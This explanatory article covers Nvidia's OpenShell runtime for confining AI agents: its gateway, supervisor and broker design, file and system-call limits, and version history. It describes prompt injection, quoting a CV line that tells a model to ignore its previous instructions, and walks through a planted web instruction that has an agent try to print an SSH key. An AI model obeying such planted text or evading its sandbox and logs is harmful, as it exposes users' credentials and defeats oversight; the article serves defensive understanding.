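# Nvidia's Agent Toolkit and the OpenShell runtime for AI agents

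## What Nvidia released in March 2026

Nvidia's Agent Toolkit is a collection of open-source software and openly released language models for building AI agents. The chip company announced it on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its annual developer conference. Most of the collection already existed. The main new piece was OpenShell, a program that confines an agent and controls which files it can open and which outside services it can contact. Nvidia released NemoClaw with it, a package that installs OpenShell and sets up a popular agent, OpenClaw, to run inside it.

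### Agents and the software around them

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or calling services, to reach a goal. The model itself only produces text, so a second piece of software, which developers call a harness, passes it the goal, reads its reply, runs any command the reply contains, adds the result to the text the model will see next, and repeats the process until the task ends. In a press release of 1 June, Nvidia (2026) listed orchestration, context, memory, tool use and security among a harness's functions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run program code, are harnesses, and so is OpenClaw. The text that accumulates as the process repeats is the agent's context. After a long job, it may hold hours' worth of documents, error messages and web pages.

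OpenShell is a runtime for AI agents, meaning the software environment in which they run, as a web browser is for the scripts on a web page. It gives each agent a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can reach only what someone has granted it. It also applies a policy to each sandbox, a text file of rules about the files, destinations and credentials that the agent may use.

### Why an agent carries more risk than a chatbot

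A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead people, but most of the harm occurs only if someone acts on the answer, whereas an agent acts by itself. In its launch post for OpenShell, Nvidia described the worrying case as an agent with persistent shell access, live credentials, the ability to rewrite its own tools and six hours of accumulated context.

The shell is the computer's command line, and it lets an agent do nearly everything the user's account can, including deleting files. Live credentials are passwords and access keys that work immediately, so a mistake can affect a company's database or mailbox as well as the laptop. The long context may hold confidential material that the agent could pass on, and any page in it may contain instructions planted by a stranger. Nvidia also raised concerns that agents install unreviewed skills (add-ons that teach them a task) and start subordinate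 agents that can inherit unintended permissions.

Security engineers call the planted instruction a prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example. A recruiter asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model follows that instruction. The system only scores documents, which suggests that Nvidia went too far in writing that a stateless chatbot "has no meaningful attack surface". However, wrongly shortlisting a candidate does much less harm than leaking a set of passwords.

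Databases once had a weakness that looks similar. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by keeping commands and user input strictly separate. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, because a model predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to favour its user's instructions or by marking outside text as untrusted, but neither rules it out. He advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the consequences with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code with no language model in it. Without such limits, an attacker could do as much damage as they could with direct access to the agent's tools. OpenShell is a safeguard of this kind. It restricts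 what a model can do after obeying a planted instruction, but does not prevent the model from obeying it.

These worries applied to OpenClaw, an agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, receives instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram or Signal, and relies on an external model such as Claude for reasoning. On 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects they like. OpenClaw needs access to email, calendars and files to be of much use. Researchers at Cisco tested one third-party skill for it and found that the skill sent data out without the user's knowledge. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers in government agencies and state-run enterprises. Nvidia took the word "claw" from OpenClaw and uses it for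 any long-running autonomous agent.

### The announcement and what was new in it

When Nvidia launched OpenShell, it claimed that nobody had yet built the infrastructure to run claws more safely. It said that existing harnesses, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, could run inside OpenShell without code changes, and that even a compromised agent could not override its constraints. It also said the same design would work for a single developer's machine and a company's whole computing cluster. The trade press mostly ignored these claims and led with the consumer angle. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026) presented OpenShell mainly as a way to add privacy and security guardrails to OpenClaw.

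The claim to be first is too broad. The list of protections in Nvidia's *Ecosystem*, a documentation page from July 2026, shows that OpenShell confines agents with features that Linux already had. Researchers had also proposed ways to limit agents from outside the model, including in two 2025 papers that David C pointed his readers to. Nvidia could fairly say that its package was new, because it combined these pieces for agents and let an operator change the rules while the agent works.

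The rest of the toolkit was older. It contained:

- **Nemotron**, Nvidia's family of language models with openly released weights. Nvidia was already adding models to the family in 2025, among them one for understanding documents and video and another for detecting unsafe content.
- **AI-Q**, a design, or "blueprint", for an agent that researches a question and writes a cited report. Sessions, in *NVIDIA Unveils AI-Q Blueprint to Connect AI Agents*, had introduced it in 2025 as a reference design for agents that draw on a company's own data. In March 2026 Nvidia could add that it led two public rankings.
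- **Skills** such as cuOpt, an engine for routing, scheduling and similar optimisation problems. Nvidia had announced plans to open its source code well before the toolkit existed. As a skill, it becomes something that an agent can call on during a task.
- **OpenShell**, the new runtime.

Nvidia has since added to the list. By June it counted NemoClaw and more of its software libraries as part of the toolkit, and in December the definition on its NemoClaw product page also included BioNeMo and Omniverse, its platforms for biology and 3D simulation. "Agent Toolkit" is best read as the name for a product family whose members change. A developer who says she uses it may be running OpenShell, or only one Nemotron model.

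### Four names that are easy to confuse

Nvidia's NeMo Agent Toolkit is a separate, older product. It is a programming library that connects existing agents to data sources and records how efficiently they use tools and how much computation they consume. Nvidia released it in 2025 as the Agent Intelligence toolkit (AIQ), on the same day as the AI-Q blueprint. Nvidia later renamed it without changing the underlying technology. According to the release notes, it did so to align the name with its NeMo product family.

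| Name | What it is | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Toolkit | The whole collection of models, agents, skills and runtime | Announced 16 March 2026 |
| OpenShell | The runtime that confines an agent | New in March 2026 |
| NemoClaw | A package that sets up an agent inside OpenShell | New in March 2026 |
| NeMo Agent Toolkit | A library for connecting and measuring agents | Released in 2025 under another name |

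Analysts confused the names from the start. *At GTC 2026, NVIDIA Stakes Its Claim on Autonomous Agent Infrastructure* (Patience and Ashley, 2026), an analysts' note from launch day, said the toolkit had three components and called NemoClaw its secure runtime, which is actually OpenShell. Nvidia is partly responsible for the confusion because, under its December definitions, the toolkit includes NemoClaw and every NemoClaw blueprint includes parts of the toolkit.

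A user installs NemoClaw with one command. An installer fetches the supporting software, and a setup wizard then asks which model provider to use, creates an OpenShell sandbox, applies a default policy and starts a fresh copy of OpenClaw inside. OpenClaw then does the user's work while OpenShell confines it, and the user manages both with NemoClaw, which stays on the host computer. In a short notice introducing the package, Nvidia said that NemoClaw also installs open models like Nemotron, which can run locally on a suitable machine. Running models locally is optional. In the May version of NemoClaw's README file (Nvidia, 2026), the sample installation uses a Nemotron model on Nvidia's hosted service, and the hardware requirements list four virtual processors, 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk, with no mention of a graphics card.

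OpenShell can run OpenClaw without NemoClaw, using a ready-made sandbox that also starts with one command. According to the July documentation, NemoClaw adds a stricter policy and reduces manual work. It removes compilers and network-probing tools from the sandbox so that a misbehaving agent has fewer tools to use, and it caps the number of processes at 512 so that a runaway program cannot exhaust the machine's resources. It also connects the chat channels and checks that its blueprint is authentic before applying it, so two machines end up with the same sandbox. Nvidia recommends OpenShell alone for teams with their own agent or an unusual layout.

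By December 2026, Nvidia was describing NemoClaw as a collection of blueprints, and users could choose Nous Research's Hermes agent or LangChain's Deep Agents instead of OpenClaw.

### Safety, capability and autonomy

To make the case for OpenShell, Nvidia argued in the launch post that a long-running agent needs to be safe, capable and autonomous, but that existing approaches reliably deliver only two of the three. An agent without access to tools and data is safe and needs no supervision, but it cannot finish the job. An agent that has access but must ask before every step is safe and capable, but someone has to supervise it constantly. An agent with full access and no supervision can finish the job, but the only protection is the agent's own restraint.

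Nvidia considers that last arrangement critical because it puts the guardrails inside the process, or running program with its own memory, that they are supposed to guard. Nvidia calls the internal protections in harnesses such as Claude Code valuable, but anything that corrupts the agent may also corrupt those protections. Instructions in the prompt are weaker still. If the prompt tells the model never to reveal a password, an attacker can plant text telling it the opposite, and the model receives both as text through the same channel.

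OpenShell enforces its rules from outside the agent's process. When the agent tries to open a file or reach a server, OpenShell checks the attempt against the policy and allows it only if the policy grants it, regardless of the model's reasoning. Nvidia compares this to browser tabs, where a web page cannot read what is open in another tab and the browser controls the page's access to the camera.

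This is a sound answer in principle to the problem of agents policing themselves, and it agrees with what David C had recommended three months earlier. It does less for the other two parts of the trade-off. Someone still has to write the policy, and a narrow one leaves the agent without the access it needs. In that case, Nvidia lets the agent propose a change for a person to approve or reject, which brings back some of the supervision. This may still be an improvement on step-by-step approval, because one approved rule can cover thousands of later actions instead of one. That seems plausible, but Nvidia published no figures with the launch on how often agents stop to ask or how much work they complete under a strict policy.

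Nvidia claimed in its launch post that a compromised agent cannot override its constraints. In a second post on OpenShell, it made the much stronger claim that such an agent cannot leak credentials or private data. It qualified this a few paragraphs later, writing that the agent cannot move data out of its sandbox unless the policy explicitly allows it. Useful policies allow some data out, so an agent with permission to send email can send the wrong text to the wrong person without breaking any rule. A runtime that relies only on permissions would not stop it.

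### Licence and state of the software

Nvidia published OpenShell and NemoClaw under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence text and notices. This is useful for a security product because a company can read the enforcement code before relying on it.

The software was an early preview. In a May 2026 copy of OpenShell's README, Nvidia called it alpha software in "single-player mode", meaning one developer, one environment and one gateway (the central service that creates the sandboxes). In the launch post, by contrast, Nvidia had described company-wide clusters. Nvidia also told NemoClaw's users in May that the package was not ready for production and that its behaviour might change without notice. On 1 June the company declared NemoClaw "available now", but OpenShell, the part that confines the agents,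 stayed in early preview. OpenShell then changed considerably before the 0.1.x versions of autumn 2026, so descriptions of the March software are often wrong about the later versions.

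## How OpenShell is built and how an agent starts in it

OpenShell 0.1.x uses four parts to run an agent. The gateway keeps the records, the supervisor applies the policy, the sandbox holds the agent, and a compute driver builds the sandbox on Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a small virtual machine.

### The four parts

The gateway is a background service that stores which sandboxes exist, which policies apply to them and which credentials they may use, so that this information persists between sessions. Developers and administrators control it through a command-line program, `openshell`. The gateway keeps each credential in a record that Nvidia calls a provider, which links the name of a service to a key. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* documentation page for 0.1.x, the gateway also runs the policy prover, which checks proposed changes to the network rules.

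Each sandbox has its own supervisor, which gets the policy from the gateway and checks every outbound request against it. If the policy allows a request, the supervisor adds any credential that the policy permits, connects to the destination and relays the data. The agent's traffic does not pass through the gateway.

Inside the sandbox, a small OpenShell process runs beside the agent. Nvidia confusingly calls this process "the sandbox" too. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft who adapted OpenShell to hardware with stronger isolation, uses the clearer name "broker". The broker starts the agent, identifies which program made each request and forwards the request to the supervisor. It has no administrator rights and holds no credentials. It never decides whether a request may pass, because it runs on the same side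 of the boundary as the agent, which may be compromised.

The compute driver adapts this setup to the system it runs on. Docker and Podman run programs in containers, isolated environments that share the host computer's kernel (the core of the operating system). Kubernetes runs containers across many machines and groups them into units called pods. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel. On each system, the driver creates the sandbox and the supervisor separately, sets up a private channel between them and blocks every other network path out of the sandbox.

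| System | Where the supervisor runs | Channel to the sandbox | How the driver blocks other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker or Podman | In its own container | A socket file on a volume that the driver controls | The sandbox's container has networking turned off |
| Kubernetes | In its own pod | A private network service | A network rule allows only the supervisor's service |
| Virtual machine | As a process on the host | A virtual socket between host and machine | The machine has no network device |

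A driver builds the boundary and reports that it is in place, but the supervisor makes the policy decisions on all four systems. A policy that a developer tests on her laptop should therefore behave the same way on a company's cluster. Nvidia promised this in March, and the design makes the promise credible, although drivers can differ in the features they support. Most users never have to choose a driver. According to Nvidia's June developer guide, a locally installed gateway looks for a suitable driver on the machine and uses it unless the administrator has named another.

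### From the command to a running agent

In the preview versions, a developer could start Claude Code in a sandbox with one command:

`openshell sandbox create -- claude`

Everything after the two dashes is the command that OpenShell runs inside the sandbox. The line could be short because the software handled some of the setup. According to Nvidia's quickstart for the preview, the command-line program offered to create a provider from credentials on the developer's computer, and it picked up an Anthropic access key automatically if it found one. The standard container also came with Claude Code, OpenCode, Codex and GitHub Copilot installed, according to the preview's README.

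The 0.1.x procedure requires more preparation. In Nvidia's *Run Your First Agent*, the developer first imports a provider profile, a file that lists the credentials, the service addresses and the programs that may use them. She then creates a provider from the profile and chooses an image, the template for the container. Finally, she creates the sandbox, with the agent as its main process. The command has the same form as before, but usually includes the image and the provider before the two dashes. If she leaves out the image, she gets what Nvidia now describes as a default Ubuntu workload, so the old one-line command works only if that image contains Claude Code. The extra steps are a nuisance for a quick trial, but they make the developer state what the agent may reach before it starts, which seems a reasonable trade-off for a security tool.

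Suppose that she has done this on a Linux laptop with Docker. The launch then goes as follows in 0.1.x:

1. The command-line program sends the request to the gateway. The installer has already started the gateway, which listens at an address that only programs on the same computer can reach.
2. The gateway checks the developer's identity and asks the Docker driver to create the sandbox.
3. The driver creates one container for the agent and another for the supervisor. It turns off networking in the agent's container and sets up the private channel. It also gives the supervisor its first tokens, short pieces of signed text that prove which sandbox it belongs to, in files that only the supervisor can read.
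4. The supervisor connects to the broker. Each side shows the other a certificate, and the supervisor also presents a token that the gateway signed for this sandbox alone. The broker has the gateway's public key, with which it can check a token but cannot create one.
5. The supervisor confirms that the boundary is in place. The broker holds back the launch until it does.
6. The broker starts Claude Code as its child process, under restrictions on files and system calls, and OpenShell connects the developer's terminal to it.

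The supervisor also connects to the gateway for policies, credentials, logs and interactive sessions. Nvidia's summary of the launch lists this connection last, after the agent starts, but on Kubernetes at least part of it must happen earlier. There, the supervisor sends the gateway an identity token from the cluster, and the gateway has the driver verify it before issuing the tokens that the supervisor needs to reach the broker. The exact order matters little for network access, because every request from the agent waits for a policy decision.

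A developer can disconnect from a running agent without stopping it. Nvidia's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, a walkthrough for version 0.1.2, starts a coding agent called Pi and shows how to detach the terminal with two key combinations. Reconnecting replays the recent output. Because Pi is the sandbox's main process, the developer can no longer connect to the sandbox or run anything in it after quitting Pi. OpenShell keeps the sandbox so that she can still read its logs and policy.

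OpenShell 0.1.2 can copy a project folder into a sandbox when it creates the sandbox, but the same command cannot also start an agent. The developer first creates the sandbox with the copied folder, then starts Pi with a second command. Pi edits the copy, so the original files stay unchanged until she copies its changes back.

### Who contacts whom

The supervisor opens both of its connections, one to the gateway and one to the broker.

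The supervisor opens the connection to the gateway, even though the gateway issues the instructions. The May 2026 version of Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* presents this as a way to simplify compute drivers, not as a security measure. A sandbox may be in a container on a laptop, in a pod on a remote cluster or behind a router that hides its address, and each arrangement needs a different method for reaching it from outside. The gateway has one known address, so if every supervisor connects to it and keeps the connection open, the people who write compute drivers do not have to work out how to reach the sandbox. When a developer opens a terminal in a running sandbox, the gateway passes the session along this existing connection, so the developer needs no direct access to the cluster's pods.

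Policy updates use the same connection. In the May design, if a refresh failed, the supervisor kept the last configuration that had worked. This suits an agent that works for hours, because a brief network fault does not end the job, but if an administrator has just withdrawn access to a service, the agent keeps that access until a refresh succeeds. Restrictions on files and processes stayed in place either way, because changing them required a new sandbox. Nvidia's architecture page for 0.1.x does not specify whether the supervisor still keeps the old configuration after a failed refresh. The 0.1.2 walkthrough includes an option that makes the command wait for the running sandbox to receive a change, which is worth using when revoking access.

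Losing the supervisor has harsher consequences. If its connection to the broker drops in 0.1.x, the broker freezes the agent until the same supervisor process reconnects. A replacement can't take over, even with valid credentials. If the supervisor crashed six hours into a job, the sandbox would presumably have to restart and the agent would lose whatever it held only in memory. Nvidia chose to lose work rather than let an agent run unsupervised, which is the right choice for a program meant to contain agents.

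Restarting a sandbox gives it new tokens and certificates, and the old ones stop working. Nvidia recommends setting an expiry time for tokens on shared systems such as Kubernetes, while a gateway with a single local user can issue tokens that last as long as the sandbox runs. The supervisor can renew its tokens only while the sandbox exists, so deleting the sandbox ends the supervisor's access.

### Three designs in eight months

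The software that Nvidia previewed in March was built differently. nnewstech (2026), a small technology blog, described it as k3s, a lightweight version of Kubernetes, running inside a Docker container. The blog is a weak source for a technical detail, but an April version of Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* confirms the part about the Docker container. The gateway ran in the same container, and the command-line program created it automatically on first use. A remote computer needed only Docker. In the April version, a proxy (a program that intercepts network traffic) inside each sandbox checked the agent's connections against the policy.

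Version 0.0.37, released before mid-May, replaced this arrangement. Nvidia announced separate compute drivers for Docker, Podman, Kubernetes and small virtual machines, along with standard installation packages for Linux and macOS. The gateway no longer had to include its own cluster and could use whatever the machine already had. Existing users had to recreate their gateways before upgrading. The change also made many early tutorials outdated. In April, the documentation said to start a local gateway with `openshell gateway start`, but in 0.1.2 the operating system starts and stops the gateway as a service, and the `openshell` program has no such command.

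By May, Nvidia's documentation described a component called the supervisor that ran inside every sandbox. It started first, fetched its configuration from the gateway, and then launched the agent as a child process with fewer privileges. It also filtered the agent's traffic and handled its credentials. On Docker, according to the June guide, the gateway made the supervisor's program file available inside each sandbox's container.

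The third design splits that program in two. The broker takes over starting the agent, and the supervisor moves outside with the policy and the credentials. On Docker, this design uses two containers, as Abdollahi and colleagues describe in their November paper.

Nvidia made this change between the summer and 21 October, when Nvidia (2026) described a supervisor that runs "completely separate" from the sandbox. The older design was probably still in use in mid-July, because Nvidia's NemoClaw release notes from then mention a safeguard against supervisor credentials reaching child processes. That problem would be expected when the supervisor launches the agent itself. The change most likely came with 0.1.0, since Nvidia's overview of the 0.1.x series lists "new isolation primitives" as a new feature.

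The overview does not explain why Nvidia made the split. The most likely reason is that an agent in control of its supervisor can bypass the policy and alter the logs, a danger Abdollahi and colleagues point to in agent software generally. Moving the supervisor out of the agent's container puts another barrier between the two.

### Versions and dates

Nvidia announced OpenShell 0.1.0 on 28 September 2026, as Blanco (2026) reported in *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* for the hosting company Donweb. The dates of the two latest releases below come from the OpenShell entry in the Agent Security Index, a directory of security products.

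| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.x preview | Announced 16 March | First public version, inside a Docker container |
| 0.0.37 | Before 14 May | Separate compute drivers, installation packages, sign-in through a company's identity service |
| 0.0.41 | 14 May | Policy management by agents, command-line settings for a sandbox's resources |
| 0.0.85 | By 16 July | The version that NemoClaw adopted in July |
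| 0.1.0 | 28 September | Start of the 0.1.x series |
| 0.1.6 | 27 October | No gateway without authentication, suspending and resuming of sandboxes |
| 0.1.7 | 3 November | Audit logs in a single newer format, export of agents' activity traces |

OpenShell releases slowed after the summer. Nvidia announced version 0.0.41 in mid-May and reached 0.0.85 nine weeks later, nearly five version numbers a week, but averaged fewer than two a week from 0.1.0 to 0.1.7. The slower pace fits the "stable release cadence" that Nvidia advertises for 0.1.x, and it should help companies that have to test each version before they install it. Version 0.1.7 was the newest in the directory when its editors last checked the entry, on 4 November.

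Since version 0.1.6, a gateway will not start unless the administrator has configured at least one of three authentication methods: sign-in through an identity service, certificates on both sides of the connection, or tokens that the gateway signs. Before that, a gateway could run without authentication. Nvidia's June guide included an example with encryption turned off, and warned that this also removed authentication. The example accepted connections only from the same computer, which limited the danger, but an administrator could have changed that setting and forgotten the warning. The rule makes sense because the gateway stores the policies and credentials for all its sandboxes. Developers who use the standard installer should notice little change, because it was already generating certificates in June.

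On 10 November, Nvidia said it was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Kubernetes. According to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026), the organisations that build OpenShell into their products will govern the project, so Nvidia will not control later versions alone.

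## How OpenShell restricts files and system calls

OpenShell starts every agent under two sets of limits that the Linux kernel enforces. Landlock limits which files and folders the agent may read or change, and seccomp limits which system calls (requests to the kernel) it may make. The agent also runs under an ordinary user account, without administrator rights.

### Landlock and seccomp

A program cannot read a disk or start another program by itself. It has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. The command `cat`, which prints a file, makes one call to open the file and more to read it. This makes the kernel a good place to stop an agent, because even a script the model has just written needs the same calls as any other program.

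Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets a program without special rights restrict itself with rules that fit the job. Its creator, Mickaël Salaün, explains in *Landlock* (2024) that many older access controls were open only to administrators, who made the rules too broad because they wrote them separately from any particular run of a program. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page, a program lists the kinds of file access it wants to control, adds a rule that permits reading under `/usr`, and applies the rules to itself. The kernel then refuses any listed access that the rule doesn't permit. Programs that the restricted program starts afterwards inherit the rules, which matters for agents because they do most of their work by launching other programs.

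With seccomp, the kernel runs a short filter program on each system call. The filter checks the call's number and raw arguments, then allows the call or returns an error. It cannot read a file name, because the argument contains only the memory address where the name is stored. The filter can block all disk mounting, but it cannot block access to a password file while allowing access to other text files. Landlock can restrict access to specific files but cannot control most other system calls, so OpenShell uses both.

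Nvidia's marketing page *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) explains that both features also work on a Mac, where Docker Desktop runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine. The limits belong to the process and would stay with it outside the container, but they depend on a kernel that may have flaws. The page therefore overstates the protection when it claims that container escapes cannot bypass the limits.

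### The default file policy

A file policy has one list of paths the agent may only read and another of paths it may both read and change. The agent can't access any other path. The March 2026 defaults in Nvidia's *Default Policy Reference* made system folders such as `/usr`, `/lib` and `/etc` read-only. The agent could write to `/sandbox`, its working folder, and to `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files.

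According to Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the system folders are still read-only and `/tmp` writable in 0.1.x. OpenShell used to always open `/sandbox`, but now opens whichever working folder the compute driver determines. The March defaults also included `/app`, where many container images keep their main program, but developers who need it now have to list it themselves.

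This excerpt writes out the main 0.1.x default paths and adds two stricter choices:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /var/log]
  read_write: [/tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: "1500"
```

The line `include_workdir: true` makes the working folder writable. The last two blocks control what happens if OpenShell cannot apply the file policy and which account the agent uses.

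Programs have to read the system folders to run. If an agent could also write to them, it could replace installed programs or change which security certificates the sandbox trusts. This would also weaken the network rules, since they depend on which program makes a request.

OpenShell checks the lists of paths before accepting them. According to the September version of Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference*, it rejects relative paths, more than 256 paths in total, and a single `/` that would make the whole file system writable. Users therefore can't get around a "permission denied" error by adding that entry.

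### What happens when an agent tries to read an SSH key

An SSH key is a file that lets whoever holds it log in to other computers. Nvidia gives stealing these keys as an example of what Landlock should prevent. Suppose a sandbox contains a key at `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, perhaps because a developer attached her home folder, and a web page contains a planted instruction to print the key.

1. The model obeys and writes the command `cat /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which the harness runs.
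2. `cat` inherits the agent's Landlock rules and asks the kernel to open the file.
3. The kernel finds no rule that covers `/home` and refuses.
4. `cat` prints "Permission denied", and the harness adds the message to the agent's context.

If the model tries again with a Python script or a copying tool, the kernel denies access again, without involving the supervisor.

Ordinary Linux permissions would not be enough here, because they let an account read its own files. *fix(sandbox): two-phase Landlock to fix privilege ordering and add enforcement tests*, an April 2026 code change by the developer johntmyers, included a test in which Landlock blocked access to a file outside the listed paths even though the agent's account owned it.

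Landlock hides a file's contents but not its existence or size. It also applies the policy exactly as written, so if the developer copies a project containing a password file into the working folder, the agent can read that file.

A container normally can't access the host computer's home folder, so the keys in the host's `~/.ssh` folder are normally out of an agent's reach even without Landlock. Nvidia's *Which agent sandbox prevents AI agents from accessing SSH keys* (2026) credits Landlock with protecting these keys by default, which is true but overstates Landlock's role. Landlock matters more for files that came with the container image or that someone attached to the sandbox.

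### Running without administrator rights

Linux has an administrator account, root, that can override most ordinary restrictions. In the preview versions, the supervisor needed root's powers to set up the sandbox's network. It then switched to an ordinary account named `sandbox`, a step called a privilege drop, before launching the agent. A process that has given up root can normally regain it only through a specially marked program such as `sudo`. OpenShell prevents this with a kernel setting, `no_new_privs`, that makes Linux ignore the marking.

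In 0.1.x, most sandboxes no longer need to drop root privileges. The compute driver starts the broker, the small OpenShell process that launches the agent, under an ordinary account. The broker has `no_new_privs` set and holds no capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority. It checks all three conditions when it starts and exits if any is not met. Virtual machines still begin with a privileged step, but they give up the privileges before the broker starts. This is safer than the preview's arrangement because the broker never has root's powers to misuse.

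The agent inherits the broker's account unless a policy chooses `sandbox` or a numbered account. OpenShell always rejects root. Linux records file ownership by number, so an agent that runs as account 1500 has the ordinary permissions of account 1500 on any attached folder, even if that number belongs to an unrelated person on the host. Landlock still limits which of those files the agent can open, but Nvidia recommends an account that nothing else uses.

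### Which system calls OpenShell blocks

OpenShell's seccomp filters block several classes of system call:

- **Changing the sandbox's surroundings.** The agent cannot mount file systems, or create or enter certain namespaces, the separate views of the system that containers consist of. Such calls could help it to leave its container.
- **Watching other processes.** The agent cannot read another process's memory or take control of it.
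- **Reaching deep into the kernel.** The agent cannot load code into the kernel, replace it or use certain interfaces that avoid the normal checks.
- **Changing the filters.** The agent cannot install seccomp filters of its own.
- **Opening unusual network connections.** The agent can communicate with other programs in the sandbox and request ordinary internet connections, which the supervisor checks. It can also ask which network interfaces exist, but it cannot send raw network packets.

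Nvidia tightened the network rules between the preview and 0.1.x. The May 2026 version of Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* describes a filter that blocked four named types of connection. The current filter blocks every type it doesn't explicitly allow. One of the blocked types is the virtual socket, which carries the supervisor's channel to a virtual machine.

For most other system calls, OpenShell still takes the weaker approach of blocking listed calls and allowing the rest. This is probably unavoidable, because coding agents run compilers, package managers and whatever test suite a project has, and a short list of permitted calls would break many of these.

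A policy cannot change the filters, which keeps users from loosening a setting they do not understand. It also means an agent cannot use a debugger such as gdb inside OpenShell, because gdb works by taking control of another process, which the filters block.

### The order at start-up

Linux normally starts a new program in two steps. A running process creates a child process, and the child then replaces its own code with the new program. Between the two steps, the child can restrict itself, and the restrictions remain when the new program takes over. OpenShell uses this gap, so the agent's code never runs without its limits. The order in 0.1.x is as follows:

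1. The compute driver prepares the sandbox and selects an ordinary user account.
2. The broker checks its account, its lack of special powers and the features of the kernel.
3. The broker installs an early seccomp filter against mounting, kernel changes and similar calls. It then creates a launcher with filters that intercept network requests.
4. The supervisor confirms that the sandbox's boundary is in place.
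5. The launcher's child process turns off core dumps, copies of a crashed program's memory that can contain secrets.
6. The child applies the Landlock rules.
7. The child installs the remaining seccomp filters and becomes the agent.

The order matters because each restriction can block something that an earlier step needs. Nvidia explained the order in May, when the supervisor still started as root. Network set-up needed root privileges, so it had to come before the supervisor dropped them. Dropping them required looking up accounts in `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/group`, so that had to happen before Landlock, which could block access to those files. The full seccomp filter came last because it blocked system calls that the set-up used, such as the one for entering the sandbox's separate network.

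Starting without root removes the first two problems in most 0.1.x sandboxes. Nvidia gives no separate reason for the current order, but the same logic explains why the full filter still comes last.

OpenShell had a serious fault in the spring because the supervisor dropped its root privileges before opening the listed folders, which it had to open to build the Landlock rules. An ordinary account could not open folders reserved for root, and if every folder failed, OpenShell could start the agent with no Landlock rules at all. johntmyers fixed this by having the supervisor open the folders as root and the child process apply the rules after the privilege drop. Another contributor tested the change on a Linux 6.8 machine, and the log showed 14 rules applied and two skipped. Version 0.0.25 logged nothing about Landlock on the same machine, but it may still have applied the rules, because the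 old code could not log them properly. By May, Nvidia's documentation described the new two-step procedure as standard.

### Why the limits stay fixed

A process can apply Landlock rules and seccomp filters only to itself, and the kernel lets it add restrictions but never remove them. An administrator therefore cannot give a running agent access to another folder. Network rules can change while the agent runs because a separate program, the supervisor, applies them.

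OpenShell fixes the file rules, the account and the system-call filters when it creates the sandbox. To add one folder, a developer has to delete the sandbox and create another, losing any network destinations she approved while the old one was running. This tedious process encourages people to list more folders than they need at the start. But it also means that an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction cannot gain access to more files by persuading a tired developer to approve a request.

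### When OpenShell cannot apply the file rules

The policy's `compatibility` setting determines what happens if Landlock is missing or only partly works. The default is `best_effort`. In the May version, a sandbox with this setting still started on a kernel without Landlock, and OpenShell logged a high-severity warning. The alternative, `hard_requirement`, stopped the sandbox from starting.

The Linux kernel documentation recommends a best-effort approach because developers often do not know which kernel their program will run on. This is good advice for a program like a photo viewer, where some protection is better than none. It suits an agent runtime less well, because people give an agent more freedom when they believe the sandbox confines it.

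Two faults in the preview could make OpenShell drop all its file rules. In March, latenighthackathon, a contributor to the project, found that this happened under `best_effort` when one folder in the policy was missing. The contributor's fix skipped only the missing folder, which is safe because Landlock keeps unlisted folders closed. The other was the start-up fault that johntmyers fixed in April. Before that fix, OpenShell sent its messages about Landlock from a child process in which logging did not work, so an administrator reading the sandbox's log would not have seen the failure.

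Nvidia made the default much stricter in 0.1.x. OpenShell now applies a mandatory baseline of Landlock rules before it runs any agent code, and a sandbox that cannot apply the baseline does not start. The `compatibility` setting now covers only the developer's own file policy, which OpenShell adds to the baseline.

| Problem | `best_effort`, May 2026 | `best_effort`, 0.1.x | `hard_requirement`, 0.1.x |
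|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel has no Landlock | Starts with a warning | Does not start | Does not start |
| OpenShell cannot fully apply the file policy | Starts with a warning | Starts with a warning, and the baseline still applies | Does not start |

Nvidia's schema page from September still describes `best_effort` as continuing without Landlock. The newer security page, from November, explains the baseline in detail, so the September description is probably left over from the preview.

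The baseline hides OpenShell's private channel and start-up files from the agent, but it permits access to other folders that the developer may have wanted to close. If OpenShell skips the developer's policy under `best_effort`, the agent may be able to read files in those folders. `hard_requirement` is therefore the better choice for anyone who relies on the file rules, and Nvidia also advises it. With that setting, one misspelled or missing folder stops the sandbox from starting.

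The baseline also requires a newer kernel. In May, Nvidia recommended Linux 5.13 or later, but 0.1.x needs the third version of Landlock, which arrived in Linux 6.2 and can also stop a program from truncating a file. Some Linux distributions have added this version to older kernels. On other machines running Linux 5.13 to 6.1, sandboxes will not start until the administrator updates the kernel.

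## How OpenShell decides whether a network request may pass

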